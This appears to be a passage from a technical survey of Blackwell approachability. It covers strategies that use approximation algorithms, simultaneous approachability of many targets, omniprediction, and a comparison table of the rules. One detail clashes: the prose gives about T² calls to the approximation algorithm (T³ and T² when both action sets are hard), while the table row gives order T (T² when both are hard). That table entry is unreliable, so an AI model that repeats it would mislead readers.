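Every rule so far assumes the player can solve a scalar game over both action sets. When the actions are solutions of an NP-hard problem, the player may have to rely on approximation algorithms. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* treats payoffs as losses, so smaller coordinates are better, and assumes actions and losses are nonnegative. For any nonnegative linear function, one algorithm finds a player action whose value is at most α_X ≥ 1 times the minimum, and another finds an opponent action whose value is at least α_Y ≤ 1 times the maximum.

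A player who relies on an approximation algorithm cannot always approach the scaled target α_X·S. For example, suppose the player chooses a number x between 1 and 2, the payoff is (x, 1), and the target is S = {(1, 1)}. An approximation algorithm with α_X = 2 may always return x = 2. The payoff is then always (2, 1), which is not on the segment between the target (1, 1) and the scaled target (2, 2).

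The payoff (2, 1) is still at least as good as (2, 2) in both coordinates. The paper therefore uses the downward closure of the scaled target, which contains every vector that is no larger in any coordinate than some point of (α_X/α_Y)·S. If S is approachable, an efficient strategy approaches this larger set at the rate 1/√T. Suppose, for example, that the player chooses vertex covers and the opponent chooses cuts. Known algorithms find a vertex cover with at most twice the minimum weight and a cut with at least 0.878 times the maximum weight, so the scaling factor is 2/0.878 ≈ 2.28.

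The strategy lets a regret-minimising algorithm choose the direction and replaces the exact forcing action with two points x and s. The point x satisfies the halfspace inequality for the scaled target, up to a small error, but may not be a legal action. The player instead plays s, a legal action that is no larger than x in any coordinate. Because losses never decrease when a coordinate increases, the loss of s is no larger than that of x.

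If only one action set is hard, the strategy calls the approximation algorithm on the order of T² times over T rounds. If both are hard, it needs about T³ calls for the player's set and T² for the opponent's.

### Several targets at once

Hu and colleagues consider a player who has to approach m targets, each with its own vector payoff f⁽ⁱ⁾, with a single sequence of actions. If the player combines the m payoffs into one long vector and applies Blackwell's rule, the combined K can be as large as √m when each payoff has K = 1. With 1,000 targets and 10,000 rounds, the bound on the distance is then 0.316, even if the player cares only about the worst target.

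In the simultaneous version, each target has its own set of directions u, and the player wants ⟨u, average payoff⟩ to be at most a number ρ for each of them. One regret-minimising algorithm per target picks a direction u⁽ⁱ⁾ in each round. A further algorithm assigns weights w₁, …, w_m to the targets, multiplying a target's weight by a factor that grows with its last value of ⟨u⁽ⁱ⁾, f⁽ⁱ⁾⟩. The player then needs an action x with

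w₁⟨u⁽¹⁾, f⁽¹⁾(x, y)⟩ + … + w_m⟨u⁽ᵐ⁾, f⁽ᵐ⁾(x, y)⟩ ≤ ρ + ε for every y.

Hu and colleagues call a procedure that finds such an action a mixture linear optimisation oracle. It forces a single halfspace that mixes all the targets, which is harder than forcing one halfspace for each. In their example, the payoffs x₁ and x₂ always add up to 1. With ρ = 0 and equal weights, the left side is ½, so no such oracle exists for ε below ½.

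If the oracle exists, each target's average exceeds ρ by at most ε, plus the average regret of that target's own algorithm, plus L√(2 ln m/T), where m is the number of targets, T is the number of rounds and L bounds the individual inner products. With L = 1, 1,000 targets and 10,000 rounds, the last term is 0.037. If each target's algorithm has average regret 0.01, the bound is about 0.047 + ε, compared with 0.316 for the combined vector.

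Hu and colleagues developed the method for omniprediction. An omnipredictor makes forecasts that people with different loss functions can all act on, each doing nearly as well as the best of a given family of predictors. Forecasts achieve this if they are calibrated and pass a second set of tests, known as multiaccuracy. The payoffs for calibration and multiaccuracy are both linear in the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could make every expected payoff 0 by announcing them, and the minimax theorem turns these replies into an oracle. For outcomes with k classes, the method needs about (1/ε)^(k+1) examples, compared with (1/ε)^(4k+2) in earlier work. With three classes and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁴ examples instead of 10¹⁴, ignoring constants.

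### Choosing between the rules

| Rule | Computation per round | Guarantee | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's rule | Projection onto S; a forcing action | K/√t after every round | The projection is easy, or S is a nonconvex B-set |
| Gradient descent on the direction | Furthest point of S in one direction; a forcing action | K/√T for a known T | S is easier to maximise over than to project onto |
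| Gradient equilibrium | A gradient step; projection onto the allowed directions; a forcing action | 3L/√T for cones | S is a cone and a gradient-equilibrium algorithm is at hand |
| Potential function | Gradient of P; a forcing action | Convergence, at a rate that depends on P | Euclidean distance is the wrong measure, as with many regrets |
| Response-based | Optimal actions for both sides of a scalar game; one reply | K/√t after every round | Replies are easy to find, but S is hard to describe |
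| Approximate forcing | Order T calls to an approximation algorithm, or T² if both action sets are hard | Order 1/√T, for the downward closure of (α_X/α_Y)·S | Optimising over the actions is NP-hard and smaller payoffs are better |
| Simultaneous | One direction per target; a mixture oracle | Excess of ε + average regret + L√(2 ln m/T) for each target | There are many targets and the worst one matters |
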